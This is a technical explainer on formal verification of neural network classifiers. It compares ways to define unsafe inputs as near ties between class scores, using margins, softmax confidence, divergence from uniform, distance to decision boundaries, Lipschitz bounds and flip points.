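# Defining unsafe inputs to a neural network by outputs close to several classes

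## Classifiers, decision boundaries and verification queries

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute a number for every class and predict the class with the highest number. When the two highest numbers are close, a small change in either can reverse their order and change the prediction. One can therefore define an input as unsafe, based on the output alone, if the two highest numbers are too close together. Neural network verification, which proves or refutes statements about every input in a given set, provides tools for checking whether the set contains any unsafe inputs.

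Indirect definitions like this are used because a direct one is not available. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) observed in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense, since the ideal is agreement with a human observer. Bollig (2026) adds in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Verification therefore uses properties that can be stated without defining "dog".

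### From an input to a predicted class

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Every layer except the last then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer outputs one score, or logit, per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score (the argmax).

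A very small network is enough to show most of what matters about near ties. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

The score of class 1 is h1, the score of class 2 is h2, and the score of class 3 is always 0.2. The classifier picks class 1 when x1 − x2 exceeds 0.2, class 2 when x2 − x1 exceeds 0.2, and class 3 in between. On the square of possible inputs, classes 1 and 2 each cover a corner triangle of area 0.32, and class 3 covers the diagonal band between them, of area 0.36. Real classifiers do the same kind of arithmetic but are vastly larger, and nobody can read off their regions by eye. The networks in a 2022 verification contest had up to 140 million parameters, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023).

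Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For scores s1 to sm, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_m)).

The resulting probabilities are positive, add up to one and keep the order of the scores. The probability of the top class is the network's confidence, although Brix and colleagues use the word for the raw score. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores. In particular, the ratio of two probabilities, p_i / p_j, equals exp(s_i − s_j).

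### Margin and decision boundary

The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Here is the small network at three inputs:

| Input (x1, x2) | Scores of classes 1, 2, 3 | Leading class | Margin | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7, 0, 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.475, 0.236, 0.288 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 1 and 3 level | 0 | 0.355, 0.290, 0.355 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.310, 0.310, 0.379 |

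At (0.9, 0.2), class 1 has a clear lead but gets less than half of the probability because the other two classes share the rest. The margin of 0.5 determines only the ratio between the top two probabilities, which is exp(0.5), or about 1.65. So although margin and confidence are related, a threshold on one is not equivalent to a threshold on the other.

In the third row, classes 1 and 2 have equal scores at (0.5, 0.5), but the margin is 0.2 because class 3 scores higher than both. Whether this input lies on a decision boundary depends on the definition. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of all inputs on which their scores are equal. By that definition, the whole diagonal x1 = x2 is a boundary between classes 1 and 2, even though the prediction everywhere on and near the diagonal is class 3. Panahi, Nazerian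 and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, exclude such cases because they do not count an equality below the maximum score as an active decision boundary.

The stricter definition is the useful one here. It defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs on which at least two classes share the highest score. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Decision Potential Surface*, except that they use probabilities, which softmax keeps in the same order as the scores. In the small network, the boundary consists of two line segments, x1 − x2 = 0.2 and x2 − x1 = 0.2, and the margin is zero on those segments and nowhere else. Liang and colleagues argue that the top two scores are enough even with many classes, because a multiclass boundary is a union of pieces, on each of which two leading classes tie. They extend this to language models by treating every possible output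 sequence as a class, so that the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely sequences is zero exactly on the boundary.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one to the other. For the small network, this gives the same two segments. The two definitions differ when scores tie over a whole region, which is quite possible with ReLU. Suppose a two-class network gives class 1 the score max(0, x1 − x2) and class 2 the constant score 0. Wherever x1 is at most x2, which is half the square, both scores are zero, and so is the margin. If the program resolves ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, it predicts class 1 on the entire square, so there is no boundary under the second definition even though half of the inputs are exact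 ties.

That example depends on a rule for breaking ties, and there is no standard one. Bollig treats argmax as a set of classes and predicts the lowest-numbered member, so the input (0.6, 0.4) belongs to class 1. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022), the program chooses at random among the tied classes, so the same input may be assigned to class 1 or class 3, but the margin is the same under any rule.

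### Verification queries

A verification query has three parts: a network N, a precondition P that picks out the inputs in question, and a postcondition Q that the output should meet. In the formulation of Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, the query holds if

for every x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)).

A counterexample, or unsafe input, is an input that satisfies the precondition P but whose output violates the postcondition Q. Suppose Q requires the small network's margin to be above 0.1. Whether the query holds then depends on P. If P admits the whole square, the query fails, and (0.6, 0.4) is one counterexample. If P admits only inputs with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at most 0.2, the query holds, because x1 − x2 is at least 0.7 and the margin is therefore at least 0.5.

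Sampling cannot establish that a query holds, because P usually admits infinitely many inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the query holds for all of them at once. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) lists three possible results: the property holds, a counterexample violates it, or the status remains unknown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules of the field's annual competition. A tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", earns nothing for an unknown, a crash or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. When two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. This rule is sensible because anyone can test a proposed counterexample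 by running the network once, whereas no single run can confirm that a property holds.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it reports "holds" for every property that holds. Liu and colleagues also require that a complete verifier never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete by either definition.

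Authors use "sound" and "complete" differently because they apply them to different tasks. Brix and colleagues call adversarial attacks, which are heuristic searches for a counterexample, incomplete because a failed search does not show that the property holds. Szász and colleagues call the same kind of search complete but unsound, because they assume the program reports "holds" whenever it finds nothing. Both classifications reflect the fact that an attack can miss a counterexample.

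Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a range that certainly contains each score and work from these ranges. *FAME* (2026) explains that a proof from such ranges is trustworthy, but that the ranges may be too loose to prove a true property. In the small network, classes 1 and 2 never both score above 0.2, because one of h1 and h2 is always zero. A program that bounds each unit separately finds only that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. It cannot rule out that both are large together, so it must return "unknown" for a property that holds.

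A second trap is that papers differ on what the postcondition states. Afzal and colleagues and *MUC-G4* (2025) use the wanted property, while others use its negation. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) want an example network to output at least 0 on all inputs between 0 and 1, so they set the postcondition Q to "the output is below 0". The input (1, 0) gives −5, which satisfies Q and therefore violates the wanted property. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the negated form as usual in verification, and *Learning to Split* (2025) and the standard file formats also use it. In the language defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a query states the language version, declares one or more networks and then lists assertions about them. It is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions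 true. The competition treats these files as descriptions of counterexamples, so "satisfiable" (SAT) means that an unsafe input exists, and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that the network is safe in the sense of the query.

The two conventions are logically equivalent, because refuting "for every x, P(x) implies Q(N(x))" means finding an x for which P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) does not. But a formula from one paper can be misread using the convention of another, especially when it describes a near tie. Under the negated convention, "the top two scores differ by at most 0.1" describes an unsafe output, while under the other convention it requires the classifier to be undecided. From here on, the postcondition always states the wanted property, usually that one class leads clearly, and a near tie violates it.

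Negation also turns "and" into "or". "Class 1 leads" means that its score exceeds those of class 2 *and* class 3. The negation is that class 2 *or* class 3 scores at least as high as class 1, so a file that describes the counterexamples has to list both alternatives.

### Local robustness

The most familiar query of all is local robustness. It starts from a reference input x*, often an image from a test set, and a distance ε. The precondition admits every input within ε of x*, and the postcondition is that the predicted class stays what it was at x*:

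for every x with distance(x*, x) ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x*).

A common measure of distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. For the reference input (0.9, 0.2), in the worst case x1 falls by ε and x2 rises by ε, which reduces x1 − x2 from 0.7 to 0.7 − 2ε. Class 1 keeps its lead as long as this difference stays above 0.2, which is true for every ε below 0.25.

At ε = 0.25 exactly, the admitted inputs include (0.65, 0.45), where classes 1 and 3 tie at 0.2. Whether the network is still robust depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues, like Brix and colleagues, require the right class to score strictly higher than every other, so the tie is a violation. Szász and colleagues require only that it score at least as high as every other, so the tie passes. Bollig compares sets of top-scoring classes, so the tie fails because {1, 3} is not {1}. Work on robustness can usually ignore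 this discrepancy, since exact ties tend to be rare, but a definition of safety based on ties cannot.

Neither local robustness nor a margin condition implies the other. With ε = 0.2 around (0.9, 0.2), the network assigns every admitted input to class 1, so it is robust there. One of those inputs is (0.7, 0.4), with scores 0.3, 0 and 0.2. Its margin is 0.1, so a postcondition that required 0.15 would make it unsafe even though the prediction has not changed. Conversely, if the precondition admits only (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), both inputs have a margin of 0.5 and satisfy the postcondition, but the network assigns the first to class 1 and the second to class 2, so a requirement that the class stay the same fails. Robustness compares the output at one input with the output at another, or with a given label. Computing the margin requires neither a reference input nor a label, so the condition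 is easy to apply to unlabelled inputs, but it also accepts inputs that the network misclassifies with a large margin.

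## Ways to say that an output is close to several classes

Authors express that an output is close to several classes using small margins, exact ties, differences between probabilities, low confidence, averages or distances between inputs. The same output can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The table below applies six conditions to the small network from the first section. The last column gives the results after multiplying every score by ten, which doesn't change the predictions because the scores keep their order.

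| Condition for calling an input unsafe | Share of the square | Share with scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes share the highest score exactly | 0% | 0% |
| The margin is at most 0.1 | 32% | 3.2% |
| The top two probabilities differ by at most 0.1 | 72% | 6.9% |
| The confidence is below 50% | 96% | 4.4% |
| All three scores lie within 0.1 of each other | 0% | 0% |
| Some exact tie lies within 0.05 in each coordinate | 31.5% | 31.5% |

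In this network the margin is the difference between |x1 − x2| and 0.2, so it is at most 0.1 when |x1 − x2| is between 0.1 and 0.3. The inputs with |x1 − x2| of at least t fill two corner triangles with a total area of (1 − t)², so the unsafe share of inputs is 0.9² − 0.7² = 0.32. After the multiplication, the margin is at most 0.1 only when |x1 − x2| is between 0.19 and 0.21, and the unsafe share is 0.81² − 0.79² = 0.032.

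### Exact ties and margins

An exact tie is the strictest of these conditions that still concerns only the leading classes. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Using Z3 for Formal Modeling and Verification of FNN Global Robustness*, write it as a constraint on a pair of classes i and j:

s_i = s_j, and s_i ≥ s_k for every other class k.

The inequality excludes ties below the top score. Rescaling the scores or applying softmax neither creates nor removes an exact tie. A drawback of requiring exact ties is that scores of 5 and 5.000001 do not qualify, although hardly anyone would call that a clear decision. In the small network, the inputs that produce exact ties have zero area, so a randomly drawn input has zero probability of producing one.

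A tolerance τ takes care of this. An output is a near tie if its margin is at most τ. Since the leading class varies from input to input, it helps to have a formula that does not name it. Afzal and colleagues use one, with a strict inequality:

for every class i there is another class j with s_i < s_j + τ.

The top-scoring class meets this condition only if another class scores less than τ below it. Every other class meets it automatically, because the top-scoring class scores at least as high.

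"Confidence" sometimes means the margin too. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define the confidence in a class as its score minus the highest score among the other classes. This is the margin for the leading class and zero or negative for any other class. They then compute the smallest confidence δ such that a given kind of change to an input, for example in brightness, never alters a prediction made with at least that confidence. Multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies δ by ten without changing the network's robustness.

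A tolerance, or a bound like δ, means little without the scale of the scores. If one network's scores are a known multiple of another's, one can multiply the tolerance by the same factor. Two separately trained networks usually have no such common factor, and a tolerance of 0.1 may cover a wide band of inputs in one and a narrow band in the other. Dividing the margin by the difference between the highest and lowest scores would cancel the factor, but the result would then depend on the lowest score, which is irrelevant to whether the top classes are nearly tied.

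### Differences between probabilities

Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so a tolerance for them looks easier to choose. In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) give an input the label k only if the probability of class k exceeds the next highest by more than a threshold ε. Otherwise the input gets the label 0, which means that the network is not confident in its decision. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier design with a similar "no decision" class. In that design, the threshold is determined by the network's Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the outputs can change as the input changes.

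Softmax does not remove the problem of scale, as the fall from 72% to 6.9% in the table shows. It also introduces another one. If the top probability is p and the margin is g, the runner-up has probability p·exp(−g), so the difference between them is

p · (1 − exp(−g)).

This difference is small if either the margin or p is small. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one class a probability of 0.02 and splits the remaining 0.98 evenly among the others. That class is then about 20 times as likely as any other, and the margin is about 3.0. But the top two probabilities differ by only 0.019, so a tolerance of 0.05 would make this output unsafe. The same effect explains the 72% in the table. At (0.5, 0.5) the margin is twice the tolerance in the second row, but the top two probabilities differ by only about 0.07.

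Conversely, a margin of at most 0.1 guarantees that the top two probabilities differ by less than 0.05, whatever the number of classes. A test for a probability difference below 0.05 therefore catches all such near ties, but it also catches some outputs whose top probability is much larger than the second in relative terms.

Xu and colleagues have a second, very similar expression that can miss a tie. It subtracts the probabilities of two chosen classes and requires the difference to be at least ε. In one version, the chosen classes are the top two at some *other* input. Suppose these are classes A and B, and the network now outputs 0.46 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.46 for C. The difference between A and B is 0.38, so the requirement holds for any ε up to 0.38, even though A and C tie exactly. The expression is suited to checking whether B can overtake A, but a near-tie condition has to identify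 the top two classes again at each input.

### Low confidence

Athavale and colleagues give "the confidence is at least κ for every input" as an example of an ordinary safety property, where confidence means softmax confidence. An input is unsafe if its confidence is below κ. This is probably the most natural condition for a user, since many classifiers already report confidence. However, it is a poor test for near ties when there are more than two classes.

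A ten-class network could assign probability 0.28 to one class and 0.08 to each of the other nine. For another input, it could assign 0.49 and 0.48 to two classes and spread the remaining 0.03 over the other eight. The first output has low confidence but a clear leader, 3.5 times as likely as any other class, with a margin of 1.25 in log probability. The second has a margin of about 0.02. A confidence threshold of 40% wrongly rejects the first output and wrongly accepts the second. A threshold of 50% rejects both, and no threshold accepts the first while rejecting the second.

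How much the confidence reveals about the margin follows from the softmax formula. Let g be the margin and m the number of classes. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the exponential of the top score gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−g) + R),

where exp(−g) comes from the runner-up and R from the other m − 2 classes. None of them scores higher than the runner-up, so each adds more than 0 and at most exp(−g) to R. Therefore

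1 / (1 + (m − 1)·exp(−g)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

With two classes, the bounds are equal, so a threshold on confidence is equivalent to a threshold on the margin. The gap between the bounds widens as the number of classes increases.

Afzal and colleagues use these bounds to replace confidence, which involves exponentials, with conditions that are linear in the scores. For a confidence threshold b, the upper bound equals b at a margin of ln(b / (1 − b)). For b = 80% this is ln 4, or about 1.386, so a margin below 1.386 guarantees a confidence below 80%. However, a margin of 1.386 does not guarantee a confidence of at least 80%. With ten classes, it guarantees only 1 / (1 + 9/4), or about 31%, which is the confidence of an output with one score of 1.386 and nine scores of 0. Guaranteeing 80% with ten classes takes a margin of ln 36, or about 3.58. With 1,000 classes, a margin of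 1.386 guarantees only 0.4%, and guaranteeing 80% takes a margin of about 8.29.

The gap affects how to read a verifier's answer. If a user asks only about outputs with at least 80% confidence and the encoded query uses a margin of 1.386, a proof is still valid because the query covers every output the user asked about. But a reported counterexample may have a confidence as low as 31%, so the user should recompute its confidence.

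Athavale and colleagues build their approximation on the same two bounds. They prove that it differs from the true confidence by at most

(m − 2) / (√(m − 1) + 1)²,

plus a small term for approximating the exponential curve with straight pieces. For ten classes the expression equals 0.5. The worst case is a margin of ln 3, or about 1.10, which is compatible with a confidence of 25% and with anything up to almost 75%. Anyone who wants to reuse their lower bound should note a sign error: the printed formula adds ln(m − 1) to the margin where it should subtract it. Ten equal scores expose the mistake, since the printed version gives a lower bound of 90% for a probability that is 10%. Afzal and colleagues print the bound with the right sign.

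An exact tie can never have a confidence above 50%, since the two leading classes have equal shares. A threshold above 50% therefore rules out all exact ties, and a threshold of 80% ensures a margin of at least 1.386. High confidence is sufficient for a clear decision, but many clear decisions fall below the threshold. Afzal and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that a ten-class network labels correctly with a confidence of only 23.56%. Such a low confidence does not necessarily mean that another class is close, because one score of 1 and nine of 0 also give about 23%.

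### Low confidence as an excuse

Much of the work on confidence does the opposite and exempts low-confidence inputs instead of treating them as unsafe. In the "relaxed robustness" of Afzal and colleagues, a changed prediction near a reference image counts as a violation only if the network makes it with at least a chosen confidence. In one of their examples, a network classifies a photograph as a horse with 85.64% confidence. After a small perturbation, it predicts a deer with only 24.13% confidence, against 20.42% for the horse, a logit margin of about 0.17. Ordinary local robustness fails on this image, but relaxed robustness with a threshold of 80% holds because the network has low confidence on every misclassified image in the allowed neighbourhood.

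Athavale and colleagues apply the idea to all pairs of nearby inputs. If the network classifies one input with confidence above κ, they require it to assign the other to the same class. In 2024, they tested a small two-class network trained on German credit data. They found counterexamples for κ below 0.7 and proved there were none for κ above 0.75. Since there are only two classes, a confidence of 0.75 corresponds exactly to a margin of ln 3. Afzal and colleagues have since checked their own version, which starts from given images, on networks with up to 138 million parameters.

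So the same inequality can mark an input as unsafe or exempt it, depending on where the inequality appears in the query. A network that was undecided everywhere would trivially satisfy the property of Athavale and colleagues, because no input would reach the required confidence, but it would fail on every input if near-ties were defined as unsafe.

### Comparing the leader with an average

VeriFlow, a method for restricting verification to realistic inputs, comes with yet another measure. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, define the confidence in class t as

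(m·s_t − sum of all other scores) / m,

which is the score of class t minus one m-th of the sum of the others. In their experiments on images of digits, one postcondition is that whenever the classifier predicts a given digit, this number exceeds a threshold δ. For the digits 7 and 8 they set δ to 17. The formula is older than VeriFlow. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, used it with thresholds from 1 to 20.

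An average can hide a single class that scores as high as the top one. Suppose two of the ten digits score 20 and the other eight score 0. The top two tie exactly, but the formula subtracts only a tenth of the second digit's score. It gives (200 − 20) / 10 = 18, which is above the threshold of 17, so the output passes. Conversely, if one digit scores 16 and the other nine score 0, the formula gives 16 and the output fails, although its margin is 16 and its softmax confidence is above 99.99%.

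The formula's second flaw is that it divides by m when there are only m − 1 other classes. As a result, adding a constant c to every score raises this confidence by c / m, even though it changes neither the margin nor the softmax probabilities. Ten equal scores of 180 therefore give a value of 18 and also pass, although they favor no class over another.

The formula is presumably attractive because it is linear in the scores, so a verifier for linear constraints can handle it directly. But requiring a margin above δ for a given digit takes only nine linear inequalities, one for each other digit, which seems a small addition for a condition that rules out exact ties. Abu Zaid and colleagues call theirs a toy property, and their comparison of counterexamples with and without realistic inputs does not depend on the choice of formula, though the choice would matter a great deal to anyone who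 copied the formula to find near ties.

### All classes nearly equal

"Close to several classes" can also mean close to all of them. The simplest version requires the highest and lowest scores to differ by at most a tolerance. The small network never meets this condition with a tolerance of 0.1, because one of h1 and h2 is always 0 while class 3 always scores 0.2. The table therefore shows 0 for exact ties because they exist but have no area, and 0 for this condition because no input meets it.

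Xu and colleagues use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They compare the output with the uniform distribution, in which every class has probability 1/m. With natural logarithms the divergence is

D = −(1/m) · (ln(m·p_1) + … + ln(m·p_m)).

D is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the output moves away from equal probabilities. An input is unsafe if D is below a chosen bound.

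For the two ten-class outputs above, this gives the opposite of what a near-tie test should. The output with a clear leader at 0.28 has a divergence of about 0.10 because it is not far from uniform. The output with 0.49 and 0.48 has a divergence of about 2.31 because eight of its classes have almost no probability. With a bound of 0.5, the near tie would pass and the clear leader would fail.

The choice of measure matters for the paper's argument because Xu and colleagues use two. They define "uncertainty examples" as inputs that a person can label but on which the network is undecided, judged by the difference between the top two probabilities. They then measure the risk with the divergence. An input whose top two probabilities are 0.49 and 0.48 is an uncertainty example by the first condition, for any threshold of at least 0.01, but hardly by the second.

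They point out that inputs with nearly uniform outputs lie near the point where all decision boundaries meet, and that such places are sparse. Counting equations supports this, since a tie between two given classes imposes one equation on the input and a tie between all m classes imposes m − 1. In the small network, the two boundaries are parallel lines, so they never meet.

### Lying near a tie

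All the conditions so far concern the output at the input itself. An input can also be called unsafe if it is close to another input whose output is an exact tie between classes. DeepGlobal, a framework for checking a network's robustness over its whole input space, uses this idea in its "adversarial dangerous regions".

The idea did not start with ties. In a forerunner of DeepGlobal, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, identified "adversarial regions" by their shape. These were small isolated patches assigned to one class, or patches that jut out into the territory of another. Closeness between scores played no part. Zhang and colleagues later gave the definition in terms of ties. An input x belongs to an adversarial dangerous region if there is an input y such that

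- the distance between x and y is at most ε,
- two classes i and j share the highest score at y, and
- a human expert would assign y to class i.

Without the last condition, this is the definition in the bottom row of the table. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.05 can change x1 − x2 by up to 0.1, so the inputs near a tie are almost the same as those with a margin of at most 0.1. The share is 31.5% instead of 32% because some ties that would be close enough lie outside the square, near two of its corners. Multiplying the scores by ten does not move the boundary, so this share stays the same. The tolerance ε is in the units of the input, which are often easier to interpret than those of the scores. For an image, ε is a change in brightness per pixel.

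The last condition again requires a human judgement, which a margin avoids. It also requires the expert's label to be one of the two tied classes. It therefore excludes a tie between "cat" and "dog" on a clear photograph of a truck, even though this is arguably a worse failure than a tie between "truck" and "bus" on the same photograph, which it includes.

No program can consult an expert about every input, so Zhang and colleagues use distance from a class prototype instead. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. To get the prototype of a class, they average the codes of all its training images and decode the result. They treat y as a clear member of class i if it lies within a radius r of that class's prototype, where r is generally much larger than ε. This makes the condition computable, but they call inputs that close to a prototype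 only "potentially meaningful".

Zhang and colleagues also relax the tie s_i = s_j by using a fixed offset rather than a tolerance. They require s_i = s_j − e for a small positive number e, so that class j leads class i by exactly e. In the small network, with i = 1, j = 3 and e = 0.05, the inputs that meet this condition form the line x1 − x2 = 0.15, which has zero area, as the boundary did. They add the offset so that the network definitely predicts class j for an input near the prototype of class i, which makes every solution a candidate for a misclassification instead of a tie.

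*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses distance in a similar way, but to define a probability. Its "boundary risk" is the probability that the network classifies a randomly drawn input correctly but the input lies within a distance r of the decision boundary. Adding the probability of misclassification gives the probability that the network assigns a class other than the input's true class to the input itself or to something within r of it. The true label here belongs to the input x, whereas in DeepGlobal the expert labels the tie y. An input can therefore contribute to the boundary risk even if the nearest tie is an image that nobody could label.

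Distance to a tie is harder to compute than the other conditions. One run of the network gives the scores at x, and from them the margin, the probabilities and the confidence. Deciding whether a tie lies within ε of x requires checking every input in that neighbourhood, which is itself a verification query.

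## How far a near tie is from a change of class

At a near tie, whether a small change to the input would change the prediction depends on how quickly the scores change with the input. If that rate has a known upper limit, the margin between the top two scores gives a distance within which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same.

### From margin to distance

Suppose an input x has margin m, and the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the input moves. Take any input y in a different class and follow the straight line from x to y. The scores change continuously, so somewhere on the line the leading class ties with another and the margin is zero. A fall from m to 0 at a rate of at most L takes a distance of at least m/L. Therefore

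every input closer to x than m/L has the same class as x.

L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, and its value depends on how one measures distance. In the small network, the margin changes at most as fast as x1 − x2. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, moving one unit can change x1 − x2 by up to 2, so L = 2. The input (0.9, 0.2) has a margin of 0.5, so its safe radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This radius is exact because the nearest tie, at (0.65, 0.45), is 0.25 away. With Euclidean distance, L = √2 and the radius is about 0.354, which is again the distance to that nearest tie.

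Elsewhere in the square, the bound can be smaller than the distance to the nearest tie. At (0.05, 0), the margin is 0.15, which guarantees a radius of 0.075. The nearest tie is at (0.2, 0), twice that distance away, because x2 cannot fall below zero.

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, so m/L stays the same. The ratio therefore avoids the scale problem that makes a tolerance on the margin alone hard to choose, but computing it requires knowing L.

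Xu and colleagues prove a version of this bound as a theorem about safe radii. They start from an expression s(x) that is negative when the output is unsafe, such as the difference between the probabilities of two chosen classes minus a threshold. For all inputs y within a distance d of x, they define Q as the largest value of

|s(x) − s(y)| / distance(x, y).

Then s cannot become negative within a distance s(x)/Q of x, if that distance is at most d. Q is calculated only from pairs of x and a neighbour, so it can be smaller than L and give a larger radius.

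Xu and colleagues conclude that the predicted class stays the same within this radius, but that follows only if the expression covers every rival class. For classes 1 and 2 of the small network, the difference in scores at (0.9, 0.2) is 0.7 and changes at a rate of at most 2. The formula therefore gives a radius of 0.35, but some inputs just over 0.25 away are assigned to class 3. Computing a radius for each rival class and keeping the smallest corrects this error.

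A second weakness is that the search used to compute Q is guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point, which may not be the maximum. If the search misses the steepest direction, Q will be too small and the radius too large, so the computed radius is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

A usable upper bound on L is hard to get for large networks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call the numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous. Designers can build networks with a small known L, but these tend to be less accurate. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) states the bound with a local constant, which has to hold only near the input and so can be much smaller.

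### Flat and steep networks

The bound works in only one direction. If m/L is large, the boundary is far away, but if the margin is small, the boundary may be near or far. A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two classes shows both cases:

score of class 1 = 10 · max(0, x − 0.5)

score of class 2 = 0.1 · max(0, 0.5 − x)

The boundary between the classes is at x = 0.5. At x = 0, where the network is flat, the margin is only 0.05 although the boundary is 0.5 away. At x = 0.55, where the network is steep, the margin is 0.5 although the boundary is only 0.05 away. With a tolerance of 0.1, a near-tie test flags the first input and passes the second, but a user who worries about small changes to the input would want the opposite.

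The bound holds for both inputs. With L = 10 for the whole network, it guarantees a distance of at least 0.005 to a change of class for the first input, where the true distance is 100 times larger, and at least 0.05 for the second, which is the true distance.

### Flip points

One can instead search for the nearest tie directly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any input on a decision boundary a flip point. For an input x in class i and a rival class j, one finds the closest flip point y by minimising its distance from x, subject to i and j sharing the highest score at y. Doing this for each rival and taking the shortest distance gives the distance from x to the boundary. From (0.9, 0.2) in the small network, the closest flip point between classes 1 and 3 is (0.65, 0.45). There is none between classes 1 and 2, because class 3 scores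 higher wherever those two tie.

The search targets a tie because there is usually no nearest input in another class. For any input on the far side of the boundary, another lies slightly closer.

The constraints contain the network, so the problem is not convex, and a solver may stop at a flip point that is not the closest. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tried algorithms from three optimisation packages and their own homotopy method, which turns an easy problem step by step into the real one. The algorithms almost always reached the same point, though for fewer than 5% of images the interior-point methods found a closer one. This agreement suggests, but does not prove, that the point they reached is usually the closest. The distance to any flip point is still an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and m/L is a lower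 limit.

An estimate that needs less computation divides the gap between two scores by that gap's slope at x. On a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that this underestimated distances below 0.01 by a factor of about 2 and longer ones sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Moving in the direction of the slope until the class changed gave a much better estimate, averaging 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, however, the path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

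An adversarial attack can also overstate how far an image is from a change of class. For one image, an attack limited to a distance of 0.5 returned a misclassified image 0.494 away, although there was a flip point 0.178 away. The attack searches for the most strongly misclassified image within its limit, so it can continue past the boundary.

The 2019 experiments also show that steep networks are a practical problem. One of the digit classifiers in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* labelled an 8 as a 3 with 98% confidence. The runner-up had a probability of at most 2%, so the margin was at least ln 49, or about 3.9. Yet the closest flip point, between 3 and 8, was only 0.16 away. The flip point for the next closest class was 0.56 away. Two such networks made more than 73% of their mistakes with at least 80% confidence, but almost all of them were close to a boundary.

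### Margin consistency

In 2019, finding a flip point for an image on a small network took about a second on a laptop. Even a short search may be too slow for a large classifier that has to answer immediately, so it would help if the margin at least ranked inputs correctly by distance to the boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller margin is also closer to the boundary. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius ε, some threshold on the margin separates the inputs that a change of size ε can flip from those it cannot.

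The one-input network above is not margin-consistent, even though its scores satisfy a Lipschitz bound. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that, in general, a Lipschitz bound limits how large the margin can be at a given distance but does not prevent a closer input from having a larger margin than a more distant one.

They tested 19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. All 32 had been trained for robustness in some way, usually on deliberately perturbed images. For each of the 10,000 test images, they used an attack called FAB to search for the smallest perturbation that altered the class, measuring its size by the largest change in any pixel. They then ranked the images by this distance and by margin, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite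 ones.

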